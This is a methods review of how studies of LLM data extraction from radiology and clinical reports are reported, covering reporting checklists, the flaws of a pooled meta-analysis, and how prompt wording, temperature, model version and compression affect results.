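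The name "GPT-4o" doesn't identify an exact version. Park and colleagues list three releases from 2024 that a user of the chat website might have received under that name. The study's authors don't explain how they chose the 500 reports, how many radiologists labelled them or how often those radiologists agreed. They also don't give the prompt or the temperature. The most serious problem is that they seem to have improved the prompt on the same reports they used to obtain the 96% result, although the word "validated" makes this uncertain.

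A version that follows TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM, and adds the missing extraction details, might read:

> We drew 500 patients at random from the 2,140 who had a chest CT at Hospital A between January and June 2024, and used each patient's first report. We assigned 100 reports to prompt development and 400 to testing. For an external test, we used reports from 200 consecutive patients at Hospital B, starting on 1 July 2024. All reports were free text in English, and we excluded none. The ethics committee approved the study and waived consent. Two radiologists with six and 11 years' experience independently labelled every report without seeing the model's answers. They recorded pleural effusion, pneumonia and lung nodule as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned, and the largest nodule's size in millimetres. Supplement 1 contains their guidelines, with a definition and examples for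 each field. Kappa was 0.91 for effusion, 0.76 for pneumonia and 0.88 for nodule. A third radiologist settled disagreements. We used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 (OpenAI; proprietary; training data to October 2023) from 3 to 5 March 2025 and did not change its weights. We chose the API so that we could send each report as a separate query and set the temperature to 0. One author, who had not seen the test reports, tried nine prompts on the 100 development reports. We kept the prompt with the highest average F1 and fixed it before opening either test set. Its wording follows the annotation guidelines. Supplement 2 contains all nine prompts and our script. The reports have never been public, so the model's training data probably did not include them. We queried each test report three times, scored the first answer and measured how often all three agreed. We counted an answer as wrong if it broke the required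 format, and a nodule's size as correct only if it matched to the millimetre. For each finding and hospital, we report a four-by-four table of labels against answers. We also give precision, recall and specificity for "present", with 95% confidence intervals, treating the other three labels as negative. We do not average across fields. Our code is public, but privacy rules prevent us from sharing the reports.

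The new version is several times longer, so a journal with a tight word limit might move half of it to a supplement, which Park and colleagues allow. Items on funding, computing resources and intended use belong elsewhere in the paper.

Most of the additions would have taken only a sentence each. But a second annotator, a separate set of reports for the prompt and a test at another hospital are changes to the study itself, so rewriting the paper could not add them.

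### Which journals require a checklist

Few radiology journals recommended an AI checklist when last surveyed in July 2023, before the first LLM checklists appeared. *The endorsement of general and artificial intelligence reporting guidelines in radiological journals* (Zhong, Xing and colleagues, 2023) examined the author instructions of 117 journals. Two recommended CLAIM, but neither required a completed form, and no journal mentioned any of the nine other AI guidelines on the researchers' list. By contrast, 27 journals required a completed checklist or flow diagram for CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials.

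*Meta-research on reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence* (Koçak, Keleş and Köse, 2024) surveyed 98 of the more highly cited imaging journals in September 2023. Five recommended an AI checklist, and three of those required authors to submit it. The two surveys covered different journals and guidelines, which explains the small difference.

| Journal | Checklist | Policy | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
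| Three of 98 leading imaging journals | CLAIM | Recommended to authors | September 2023 |
| *European Radiology* | CLAIM | Reviewers check that authors supplied it | September 2023 |
| *Ultrasound in Obstetrics and Gynecology* | Original TRIPOD | Completed form required | September 2023 |
| *Korean Journal of Radiology* | MI-CLEAR-LLM | Plans to ask authors, reviewers or both to use it | September 2024 |

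Seong Ho Park, the Korean journal's editor-in-chief, is the lead author of MI-CLEAR-LLM. Mese and colleagues propose that journals adopt REFINE. Policies may have changed considerably since the surveys, so authors should consult a journal's current instructions.

### The case against checklists

One complaint about reporting checklists is that there are too many. Besides the checklists above, researchers have produced some for single specialties. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* includes a 26-item checklist for machine learning in urology. Authors have to work out which checklist applies, and even experts can misread them. For example, Mese and colleagues describe TRIPOD-LLM as a checklist for diagnostic and prognostic prediction models, although Gallifant and colleagues explicitly extended it beyond prediction.

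The lists overlap partly because some of the same people worked on them. At least six of FLAIR's authors, and five of the seven who wrote the MI-CLEAR-LLM update, also worked on REFINE. If the three lists agree that temperature matters, their agreement therefore does not amount to three independent judgements. The shared authorship also makes it harder to see why the field needed separate lists.

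Overlap between checklists saves some work, because a paper that reports model versions and prompts for one checklist has already reported them for the next. But a team still has to find each list's extra items. A single shared core, with a short supplement for extraction, would serve authors better. Mese and colleagues suggest something similar for future versions of REFINE.

A more serious objection is that authors ignore checklists or tick them without changing anything. Khoruzhaya and colleagues found that 211 of 216 studies on medical summarisation cited no reporting standard. *Reporting checklists* (2026), a commentary on CLAIM, cites earlier research in which few papers using CLAIM included a completed form, and many of those forms contained errors.

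The largest body of evidence also comes from CLAIM. In *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, Koçak, Köse and colleagues (2025) combined 33 reviews with 1,458 assessments of imaging studies. In the 18 reviews that accounted for inapplicable items, studies reported an average of 63% of the applicable items. The median was 68% in the 421 studies that the team examined individually.

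Studies published after CLAIM appeared in 2020 reported a larger share of applicable items than earlier ones (p = 0.004), but the evidence that CLAIM caused this is weak. The number of items reported did not differ significantly (p = 0.15), so part of the change may be due to which items reviewers considered applicable. Reporting did not keep improving after 2020. More than half of the 421 studies came from one review of brain tumour research, and the researchers who wrote the individual studies may never have used CLAIM.

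From 1997 to 2024, authors became more likely to show how cases entered the study and to explain their sample size, but less likely to define their data elements, justify their reference standard or report how much annotators varied. The declines were smaller after 2020 and could be due to chance. These were studies of image-reading software, but extraction studies depend most on the items that declined.

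The measurements are uncertain. Several people assessed the papers in 28 of the 33 reviews, but only three of those reviews measured how well the assessors agreed. Reviewers also complained that some items were vague and that all items counted equally, so a missing registration number lowered a paper's score as much as a missing reference standard did.

The evidence that checklists improve reporting is stronger where journals make them compulsory. Zhong and colleagues cite studies showing that reports of diagnostic tests and systematic reviews improved in *Radiology*, *European Radiology* and the *Korean Journal of Radiology* after those journals required the relevant guidelines. Koçak, Keleş and Köse describe a similar, marked improvement at a surgical journal. But abstracts of interventional radiology trials in 61 journals with varying policies showed no obvious improvement after their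 guideline was updated. Before-and-after comparisons can't rule out the effects of other changes at a journal, such as stricter editors, and none of these studies tested an LLM checklist. Still, the pattern suggests that publishing a checklist does little unless someone enforces it.

The editorial *Reporting checklists as compulsory supplements to artificial intelligence manuscript submissions* also argues that journals must require the checklist, authors must follow it and reviewers must check every item. The last step is demanding because a reviewer has to compare 40 or more answers with the paper. For an extraction study, reviewers would catch many of the worst problems by checking only a few items: how the authors chose the reports, who labelled them, whether anyone tuned the prompt on the test set, and how each field scored.

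Checklists can also help before a study begins. *Quality of reporting of studies on artificial intelligence in radiology* points out that AI studies have clinical and technical sides, but many teams are expert in only one. Radiologists who read MI-CLEAR-LLM while planning a study would learn to record the exact model version, and engineers who read TRIPOD-LLM would learn to recruit a second annotator. A team that first opens the checklist when submitting the paper may still be able to look up the model version, but adding a second annotator will take weeks of extra work.

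## Pooled accuracy figures and the studies behind them

A meta-analysis averages results from separate studies, so it depends on what those studies reported. Yang, Jiang and colleagues published a large one on radiology reports in October 2025, *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information*. They searched six databases up to November 2024 and pooled 28 studies, with 421,692 extracted items from 51,187 reports. On average, the software had a recall of 91% and a specificity of 96%. The individual results vary so much that these averages are a poor guide to how any particular system will perform.

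### The pooled results

Yang and colleagues reduced each study's results to counts of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. If a study covered several fields, they added the counts across fields. They then fitted a random-effects model, which assumes that true accuracy differs between studies and estimates the average.

| Statistic | Pooled result (95% confidence interval) | Meaning |
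|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | 91% (87–93%) | Share of true cases found |
| Specificity | 96% (93–97%) | Share of true negatives left negative |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 21.7 (13.1–35.8) | How many times more often the software flags true cases than true negatives |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.10 (0.07–0.14) | Share of true cases missed, divided by the share of true negatives left negative |
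| Diagnostic odds ratio | 220 (112–435) | (TP × TN) / (FP × FN); 1 means the software is useless |
| Area under the summary curve | 0.98 (0.96–0.99) | How well the software separates positives from negatives across all cut-offs; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect |

The odds ratio is convenient for comparing studies because it combines two kinds of error, missed findings and false ones, in one number. It therefore doesn't show which kind the software tends to make.

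The pooled figures do not include precision, which is the figure many users need most. With 91% recall and 96% specificity, precision would be about 85% if 20% of items were positive, 54% if 5% were, and 19% if 1% were.

### How much the studies differ

Yang and colleagues report an I² of 100%. I² is the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. It does not measure how large those differences are. When studies count tens of thousands of items each, chance adds little variation, so I² can approach 100% even if the studies' true accuracies differ by only a few percentage points.

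The variance between studies is more informative. After allowing for characteristics such as language and type of model, Yang and colleagues found a remaining variance of 3.284 in the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. The characteristics explained none of the variation, so this is close to the total. It gives a rough range for the result of a new study:

- The logarithm of 220 is 5.39.
- The standard deviation is the square root of 3.284, or 1.81.
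- About 95% of studies should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, between 1.84 and 8.95.
- Converted back, those limits are odds ratios of roughly 6 and 7,700.

This range is an approximation from the published figures, and Yang and colleagues do not report it. It ignores the uncertainty in the average, so a full calculation would give a slightly wider range. If software had equal recall and specificity, an odds ratio of 6 would mean about 71% on both, and 7,700 would mean about 99%.

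The published counts show a similar spread. The highest finite odds ratio comes from *Performance of an Open-Source Large Language Model in Extracting Information* (Le Guellec, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2024), which tested an LLM on emergency brain MRI reports. The pooled result covers whether the patient had been injected with contrast medium, a substance that makes some tissues easier to see. The table gives the three lowest odds ratios and three of the highest.

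| Task | Reports | Recall | Specificity | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying Spanish radiology reports (2015) | 248 | 83.5% | 48.8% | 5 |
| Finding cases that need urgent communication (2019) | 480 | 90.0% | 48.3% | 8 |
| Finding reports that call for follow-up imaging (2020) | 1,200 | 50.0% | 90.9% | 10 |
| Finding sites of metastases (2024) | 460 | 91.8% | 99.6% | 3,020 |
| Extracting findings from brain scan reports (2019) | 266 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 6,608 |
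| Detecting use of contrast medium (2024) | 586 | 99.4% | 98.6% | 11,651 |

These tasks have little in common. Deciding whether a patient needs urgent attention takes judgement, whereas the use of contrast medium is usually stated in the report. The pool even includes software that removes patients' personal details from reports and software that detects negated phrases, so the average accuracy doesn't show how well software performs any one task.

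### Complexity and prevalence

Yang and colleagues found one study characteristic associated with accuracy. Studies that extracted findings about a single body part had a pooled odds ratio of 447, compared with 90 for studies of several. In a regression that included all the characteristics, the difference was about tenfold, with a wide confidence interval (1.3 to 71). The characteristics as a group were not significant (p = 0.57), so this result could be due to chance. It is plausible, though, because reports on several body parts use more varied language.

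Earlier evidence supports this. In *Deep Learning-Based Natural Language Processing in Radiology*, Olthof, van Ooijen and Cornelissen (2021) trained four kinds of neural network, including BERT, on two sets of reports from a Dutch hospital. One set contained 2,469 X-ray reports on minor arm and leg injuries, and the other contained 2,255 reports on chest X-rays and CT scans. All four networks performed worse on the chest reports, which varied more in length. BERT performed best on them.

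Olthof and colleagues also varied the training data, using 84 combinations of positive and negative injury reports and 45 of chest reports. As the share of positives rose, recall tended to rise (correlations of 0.74 for injuries and 0.61 for chest) and specificity tended to fall (−0.75 and −0.88). A network trained mostly on positive reports apparently learns to label findings as present too often. The test reports stayed the same throughout, so this effect is separate from the way precision depends on prevalence in the test set. Readers assessing trained software therefore need to know how common the finding was in both the training and the test reports.

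The comparison between injury and chest reports is less conclusive. The two sets differed in the finding, report length and the share of positives (36% and 16% in the test sets), so Olthof and colleagues could not isolate the effect of complexity.

A prompted LLM has no labelled training set to balance, but its performance still depends on the task. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) tested LLMs on English, Dutch and Czech medical reports and concluded that the complexity of the information, the structure of the report and the clinical context affected performance more than model size or prompting strategy. Scores were similar across languages but slightly lower for Dutch reports on soft-tissue tumours, on which human annotators also agreed less often.

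### How incomplete reporting affects the pool

Yang and colleagues excluded studies that did not report enough information to calculate the four counts. Only about half of the older radiology studies that Davidson and colleagues reviewed gave precision or recall, so this rule could have excluded many. The excluded studies may have had better or worse results than those included, and readers cannot tell which from the pooled figures.

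Some of the included studies did not give the four counts either, so Yang and colleagues derived them from measures such as precision, recall and accuracy. The calculation is simple. The total number of errors is N × (1 − accuracy), where N is the number of items. False positives equal TP × (1/precision − 1), and false negatives equal TP × (1/recall − 1). Therefore:

TP = N × (1 − accuracy) / (1/precision + 1/recall − 2)

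Rounding can distort the result. In the first worked example, which had 1,000 reports, the software had a precision of 70%, a recall of 90% and an accuracy of 97.6%. Rounding the accuracy to 98% would lower the formula's estimate of true positives from 45 to 37 and raise the implied odds ratio from 441 to about 530.

When a study compared several models, Yang and colleagues included only the one its authors judged best. They did this to avoid making a subjective choice, but it tends to raise the average. Twenty studies did not report annotator agreement. If their labels were wrong, the four counts would be wrong too, and no statistical model could correct them without data on how often the labels were wrong.

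Comparing four of the pooled results with the original papers shows a problem in each.

| Study | Result in the pool | Original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Le Guellec and colleagues | Recall 99.4%, specificity 98.6% | One of four tasks; the hardest had 88.2% and 73% |
| Arya and colleagues | Recall 92.6%, specificity 98.1% | Only reports on which the model was more than 85% confident |
| Khoruzhaya and colleagues (2024) | 2,633 items | 2,603 test reports, with one answer each |
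| Woźnicki and colleagues | 10,514 items, specificity 94.6% | 12,768 answers, specificity 97% and 99% |

Le Guellec and colleagues also asked their LLM whether the patient had a headache, whether the scan was abnormal and whether the abnormality explained the headache. Yang and colleagues should have combined all four tasks under the method they describe, which would have lowered the odds ratio for the Le Guellec study from 11,651 to about 1,900. The odds ratio for the last task alone was about 20.

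Arya, Niederhausern and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Cancer Status Detection in Radiology Reports*, used a BERT model to sort reports into five categories, such as progressing or stable cancer. The model was 85% accurate on all the test reports and 93% accurate on the 78% or so for which its confidence exceeded 85%. Arya and colleagues proposed that people label the remaining reports, so 93% is a fair measure of the model's accuracy on its share of the work, but it is not comparable with results from software that had to classify every report.

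The pooled specificity for this study also makes the model look more accurate than it was. Each report contributes five items to the pool, one for each category. A misclassified report adds one false positive and one false negative, but the other three categories still count as true negatives. The model therefore had a specificity of 98.1% even though it misclassified 567 of 7,617 reports. Random guessing among the five categories would give a specificity of 80%.

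The extra 30 items in the third study are a much smaller problem. Khoruzhaya, Kozlov and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of an Ensemble of Machine Learning Models*, report 97% recall and 90% specificity for brain haemorrhage, and the pooled counts give almost the same figures.

### A worked example

The fourth study has a high rate of false positives, which its accuracy figure does not show. In *Automatic structuring of radiology reports with on-premise open-source large language models*, Woźnicki, Laqua and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 a template of questions about chest X-ray reports, 202 in English from a public collection and 197 in German from their own hospital. The study contributes 1,196 true positives, 483 false positives, 306 false negatives and 8,529 true negatives to the pool.

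| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9,725 / 10,514 | 92.5% |
| Specificity | 8,529 / 9,012 | 94.6% |
| Recall | 1,196 / 1,502 | 79.6% |
| Precision | 1,196 / 1,679 | 71.2% |

The LLM missed a fifth of the findings, and more than a quarter of those it recorded were false. Software that always answered "absent" would have been 85.7% accurate. Two human readers had about the same F1 scores as the LLM. Woźnicki and colleagues attribute some errors to vague phrases, such as "cannot be excluded", that do not fit a yes-or-no template.

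Precision would probably be lower in everyday use. Woźnicki and colleagues excluded reports without abnormal findings, and their final sample was about a third smaller than the 600 reports they randomly drew. If the LLM had produced false positives at the same rate on the missing third, its precision would have been about 59%. Normal reports may be easier, so precision might fall by less.

The counts are also hard to reconcile with the paper. Woźnicki and colleagues asked 32 questions about every report, which makes 12,768 answers, or 2,254 more than the pool contains. The frequencies they published imply about 1,500 positive answers, as in the pool, so the missing answers are probably negatives. Their specificities of 99% for English and 97% for German cannot average to the pool's 94.6%. Yang and colleagues may have worked from the F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.68, which imply more than twice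 as many false positives as the specificities do. Using recall and specificity instead would give an odds ratio of about 170, compared with 69 in the pool. A published table of true and false positives and negatives would have removed the doubt.

The 10,514 items are not independent observations, because they come from only 399 reports. If a radiologist writes unclearly, the software may get several answers about the same report wrong. One error can also lead to another. Woźnicki and colleagues noticed that the LLM sometimes recorded a chest drain the report did not mention, because the patient had pneumonia and a large pleural effusion. A single misunderstanding could also recur in many reports, since "PE" stands for pleural effusion in German reports but usually means pulmonary embolism in English.

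Statisticians often estimate the effective number of independent items as:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of items, m is the average number per report and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same report. The correlation is unknown for this study, but if it were 0.1, the 10,514 items would carry about as much information as 3,000 independent ones. The most extreme study in the pool took 69,400 items from 150 reports. At the same correlation, these would be equivalent to about 1,500 independent items.

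Treating the items as independent hardly changes the pooled averages, because the studies differ so much that the model gives them nearly equal weight, whatever their size. But it makes individual studies look more precise than they are and pushes I² closer to 100%.

### Language models and older methods

Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between 13 studies of "LLMs" and 15 studies of older methods (p = 0.06). Their LLM group includes BERT-type models. Only four of the 13 studies clearly used a generative LLM, and a fifth study compared ChatGPT with two other models. The precision figures for those four depend heavily on how common positive items were.

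| Model | Reports | Positive items | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72 | 28% | 89.4% | 96.8% | 91.5% |
| ChatGPT | 847 | 33% | 91.9% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna | 586 | 88% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Llama 2 | 399 | 14% | 79.6% | 94.6% | 71.2% |

Llama 2's precision was much lower than ChatGPT's, but it would also have been about 88% if a third of the items it was tested on had been positive. All four models are now old, so these results are not a good estimate of what current LLMs can do.

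The comparison with older methods also seems to contain a copying error. In the subgroup table, the figures for the 13 LLM studies are identical to those for the 21 studies of English reports, including every confidence interval. Both groups have a recall of 90%, a specificity of 97% and an odds ratio of 251 (104–604). Two different sets of studies are extremely unlikely to produce identical figures.

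Based on the study counts, the published LLM figures are probably a copy of those for English reports. A simple average of the log odds, weighting each study equally, closely reproduces the published results for all 28 studies, for older methods and for English reports, but gives a recall of 93% and a specificity of 96% for the LLM group. A copying error would also explain why the overall recall of 91% is higher than the published recall of both types of model (90% and 88%), when it should lie between them.

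The error probably affects the p-value too. Yang and colleagues compared the areas under the two summary curves, 0.98 and 0.96, and the rounded areas and intervals in their table reproduce p = 0.06. If 0.98 belongs to the English studies, the test compared the wrong groups. A separate regression on each study's own odds ratio also showed no significant difference (p = 0.19). The pooled results are therefore not good evidence that either group is better, but they don't show that the groups are equally good either, because the two groups worked on different tasks.

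The language groups also contain errors. Yang and colleagues list the study by Le Guellec and colleagues as English only, although it used French reports from a hospital in Lille. They do the same with the 2024 study by Khoruzhaya and colleagues, which used Russian reports from Moscow. The titles of two more studies in the English group mention Spanish and multilingual reports. At least four of the 21 studies are therefore in the wrong group, so the finding that language made no difference (p > 0.99) is unreliable.

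### The case for the pooled figures

Yang and colleagues call their results robust because the results changed little in several further analyses. When they removed the two studies with a high risk of bias, recall and specificity stayed at 91% and 96%, and the odds ratio rose to 247. But they kept the studies with unclear labels, so this analysis did not address the most common problem. A separate analysis that first averaged performance within each study gave similar results, which suggests that the averaging method mattered little.

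Yang and colleagues also removed each study in turn, and the odds ratio ranged from 140 to 272. It changed most when they removed the study by Woźnicki and colleagues or a 2019 study of brain scan reports, which they attribute to the two studies' large samples. This explanation is doubtful, since six other studies had more items than either. An approximate recalculation with equal weights gives a range of about 200 to 270, so the low figure of 140 is hard to explain.

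A pooled accuracy figure could be biased even if it stayed the same when studies were removed one at a time. This check can reveal an outlier, but not a flaw that most of the studies share. If nearly every team published its best result, the average would be too high whichever study was left out.

The remaining argument is that the Deeks test found no sign of publication bias (p = 0.67). This test checks whether small studies report systematically different odds ratios from large ones, as they might if disappointing small studies went unpublished. According to *Small Study Effects in Diagnostic Imaging Accuracy*, such tests often lack the statistical power to detect bias in meta-analyses of imaging. van Enst, Ochodo and colleagues (2014), in *Investigation of publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, point out that most such methods come from research on treatments,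 which leaves reviewers of diagnostic accuracy with little guidance. The Deeks test also responds to real differences between studies, as *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* explains, so both positive and negative results are hard to interpret here.

Counting items creates another difficulty for the test, which needs to separate small studies from large ones. By this measure, the study with 150 reports and 69,400 items is the second largest in the pool, far above a study of 1,200 reports with one item each. The test also could not detect whether a team left the worst fields or models out of a published study.

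Other reviewers chose not to pool such varied results. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies of LLMs that draft medical reports. They found no outcome for which at least two studies had compatible tasks and usable data, so they described the results separately. They also did not treat several readings of the same case as independent when they could not account for the overlap.

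Extraction is easier to pool than report writing because each answer can be marked right or wrong against a label. A more useful meta-analysis would combine only studies that extract the same or similar data fields, such as sites of metastases, and would count reports as well as items. It would also give the range of accuracy expected in a new study, because a hospital choosing software needs to know how badly it might perform as well as its average accuracy.

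## Experiments on settings that papers often omit

A single word in a prompt can change an LLM's output. Lee and Shin (2024), in *How to Optimize Prompting for Large Language Models in Clinical Research*, compared the instructions "Calculate" and "Determine" in a prompt about LI-RADS categories, which grade how likely a liver lesion is to be cancer. Park and colleagues report that the two wordings gave substantially different outputs. Most radiology papers omit the full prompt and the temperature, so readers need to know how much these settings affect results. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, rewording a prompt often changed the score by only a point or two, but compressing one model to fit smaller hardware cut its accuracy from 95% to 11%.

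### Prompt wording

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the wording of the prompt shifts the probability of each possible token. If a report is clear, the right answer should remain much more probable than the others under any sensible wording, but a small change in wording can change which answer is most probable when two are almost equally likely.

In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) tested this on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. He wrote three prompts for the same fields. One was continuous prose, one told the model to quote its evidence first, and one was a questionnaire. He ran each prompt on the same 1,500 summaries with GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano.

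One field was the main reason for admission, chosen from 47 categories. With GPT-5.4, any two prompts gave different reasons for about 12% of summaries. With the smaller model, in a larger sample of 6,500, the reasons differed for 26% to 32%.

Murin had no human labels, so these figures measure disagreement between prompts rather than error. A 12% disagreement means accuracy could differ by up to 12 points between prompts, but the gap would be much smaller if each prompt was right in about half of the disputed cases. Murin had also used an LLM to revise the questionnaire prompt where its results kept differing from those of the other two, so prompts from three separate research teams would probably disagree more.

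Another 17 fields recorded facts such as kidney injury as "yes", "no" or "not documented". Of the disagreements on these fields, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". When Murin merged "no" and "not documented", the median kappa between prompts rose from 0.68 to 0.91 for GPT-5.4. An unpublished prompt therefore matters more when a field separates a denied finding from one the clinician never mentioned than when it records only whether the finding is present.

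Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used human labels in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*. They asked 14 locally run models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment, then asked every question again in different words. The accuracy of the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, changed only from 95.3% to 94.2%, but for 16 questions one wording produced the right answer and the other a clinically significant error.

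A small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was 50.4% accurate with one wording and 51.2% with the other, yet its two answers had the same meaning only 43.4% of the time. Accuracy can therefore stay almost the same even when many answers change. The models would probably be less consistent in everyday use than in this test, because the prompts listed the permitted answers and the team had dropped the 12.6% of items that its annotator labelled differently on a second reading.

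Wording mattered even less for Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values*. They extracted pressure measurements from 1,342 Portuguese reports on coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. They gave each of three general-purpose models a prompt without examples, one with three examples, and one whose examples contained impossible values. F1 for detecting a measurement stayed between 0.869 and 0.878 in all nine combinations of model and prompt. Deciding whether a report contains such a number requires little interpretation. Changing the layout of the answer template did affect one model, Mistral, but hardly affected GPT-OSS.

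Symptom extraction leaves more room for improvement. *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* compared a minimal prompt with an optimised one on 236 Dutch emergency department reports. The optimised prompt raised specificity from 92.9% to 94.3% and recall from 81.0% to 85.9%, which means it missed about a quarter fewer symptoms. If a paper omits its prompt, a hospital that writes its own could lose these gains.

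### Randomness and repeated runs

Temperature controls how an LLM chooses among possible tokens. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, then:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "present" a probability of 60% and "absent" 40%. At 0.5, the probability of "present" rises to 69%, and at 0.1 to 98%. At 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

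*Feasibility of Using the Privacy-preserving Large Language Model Vicuna* (Mukherjee, Hou and colleagues, 2023) includes an early comparison of these settings. The researchers used Vicuna to label 13 findings in chest X-ray reports and compared the majority vote of three runs at a temperature of 0.7 with the output at 0. The paper describes a temperature of 0 as "removing the randomness", but this is not always true of the commercial models that many researchers now use.

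Companies process many users' requests together and spread them across different processors, and both practices can slightly change the raw scores. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, and the probabilities it returned fluctuated. These fluctuations can change an answer even at temperature 0 if two tokens are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the fluctuations were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. They also affected short answers less, which is reassuring for extraction.

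Reasoning models are a greater concern because they generate long working before they answer, and an early difference can change everything after it. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that some do not accept a temperature of 0. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought reasoning in large language models for thyroid ultrasound interpretation* ran four reasoning models three times each on thyroid ultrasound findings. It found that 93% of Grok-3's risk categories were highly reproducible, compared with 67% of DeepSeek-R1's, though the task required interpretation as well as extraction. Users cannot set GPT-5's temperature either, but its success rate was close to 96% in all three runs of a software task in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

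*Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction* tested GPT-4o on veterinary records. The average kappa between repeated runs was 0.98 at a temperature of 0 and 0.93 at a temperature of 1, compared with 0.8 between human readers. GPT-4o was therefore more consistent than the human readers at both settings, although a model can repeat the same mistake.

The choice of model can affect how much predictions vary between runs more than the temperature does. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, researchers ran two models five times on 400 students' answers. At a temperature of 0, the GPT model's predictions varied for 15.5% of students and the Gemini model's for 1.0%. At 0.1, the figures were 16.5% and 0.8%. This difference was not visible in the models' F1 scores, which were almost the same (0.736 and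 0.730). Extraction would probably produce lower rates of variation, because finding a stated fact is easier than predicting a screening result.

Run-to-run variation usually has little effect on an average score. Suppose two runs disagree on 4% of 300 yes-or-no answers, close to the rate in *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*. On each of those 12 answers, one run is right and the other is wrong. If each run is equally likely to be right, their scores typically differ by about √12 ≈ 3.5 answers, or 1.2 percentage points. Omitting the temperature or the number of runs is therefore a minor gap in a paper that reports 95% accuracy on a large test set. It is more serious if the paper ranks two models whose scores are one point apart, or if a hospital will act on individual answers.

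Locally run models are easier to control. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 gave identical results in three runs when researchers fixed the seed, the number used to start the random number generator. Results from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no seed setting, varied slightly. However, *A review for navigating the trade-offs* cites experiments in which answers differed even with a fixed seed.

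*Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* (Grothey, Odenkirchen and colleagues, 2025) also repeated its tests of local models and got almost identical results. But depending on the model and language, between 29% and 100% of the badly formatted outputs in the second run did not match those in the first. A team could therefore improve its score by rerunning only the failures, and readers would need to know if it did.

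Murin assumed that a temperature of 0 ruled out randomness, so a small part of the disagreement he attributed to prompts and models may have come from chance.

### Model version

A new version of a model can answer the same prompt differently because its weights, the numbers learned in training, have changed. Grothey and colleagues used one prompt to extract 11 fields from 579 prostate cancer pathology reports. On the English versions, Llama 2 70B was 59% accurate and its successor, Llama 3 70B, 97%. Part of the gain came from better formatting, because the Llama 2 models produced unusable files in up to 54% of cases. In an older comparison on lung cancer CT reports, described in *Intelligent Support for Radiotherapy*, GPT-4 was 98.6% accurate and ChatGPT 84.0%.

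Authors almost always report changes this large, because they involve the model's name. Smaller updates are easier to leave out, and they may matter less. In the Finnish study, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B were 95.3% and 94.9% accurate, and their order reversed when the team rephrased the questions. Calling either one "Llama 3" would hardly have misled readers about its accuracy on this task.

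Omitting the model's size is more serious. When Murin kept the prompt the same and replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-nano, the main reason for admission changed in 46% to 48% of summaries, about four times as many as when he changed the prompt. The smaller model used vague categories such as "other" more often, which made up 44% of its labels compared with 26% of the larger model's. Without human labels, Murin could not show which model was more accurate, but the two would produce very different databases.

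### Chatbots and programming interfaces

Park and colleagues explain that a chat website may add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, recall earlier sessions and tailor its answers to the user, and that the company can change these features without notice. Two teams can therefore use the same prompt and model but get different results because one used the website and the other an API.

Researchers can remove part of this difference by opening a new chat for every report. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Reporting and Data Systems Categorization* presented each radiology case to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 in a separate interaction. A new chat doesn't remove the hidden instructions, however.

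APIs and local software let researchers force a model's answer into a fixed format, and Morgado and colleagues measured the effect. Their software blocked any token that would break the answer template. When the prompt contained no examples, GPT-OSS's F1 fell from 0.877 to 0.723 and its precision from 0.871 to 0.657. Precision recovered to 0.858 after the team added a check that deleted any extracted number that did not appear in the report, so many of the false values were probably numbers the model had made up to fill the template.

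But another model, MedLlama, needed forced formatting and gave no usable answer for any of the 1,342 reports without it. Grothey and colleagues also used forced formatting with a compressed Llama 2 model, which reduced formatting failures to between 3% and 26%, depending on the prompt. These experiments used local models, so they don't measure the effect of a chat website's hidden instructions or memory. They do show that "we used an API" is an incomplete description without the output settings.

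### Compression of local models

Hospitals that run a model on their own computers often compress it to save memory. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes. This kind of compression, called quantization, rounds each weight to eight or four bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the rounding is coarse and slightly changes the model's calculations.

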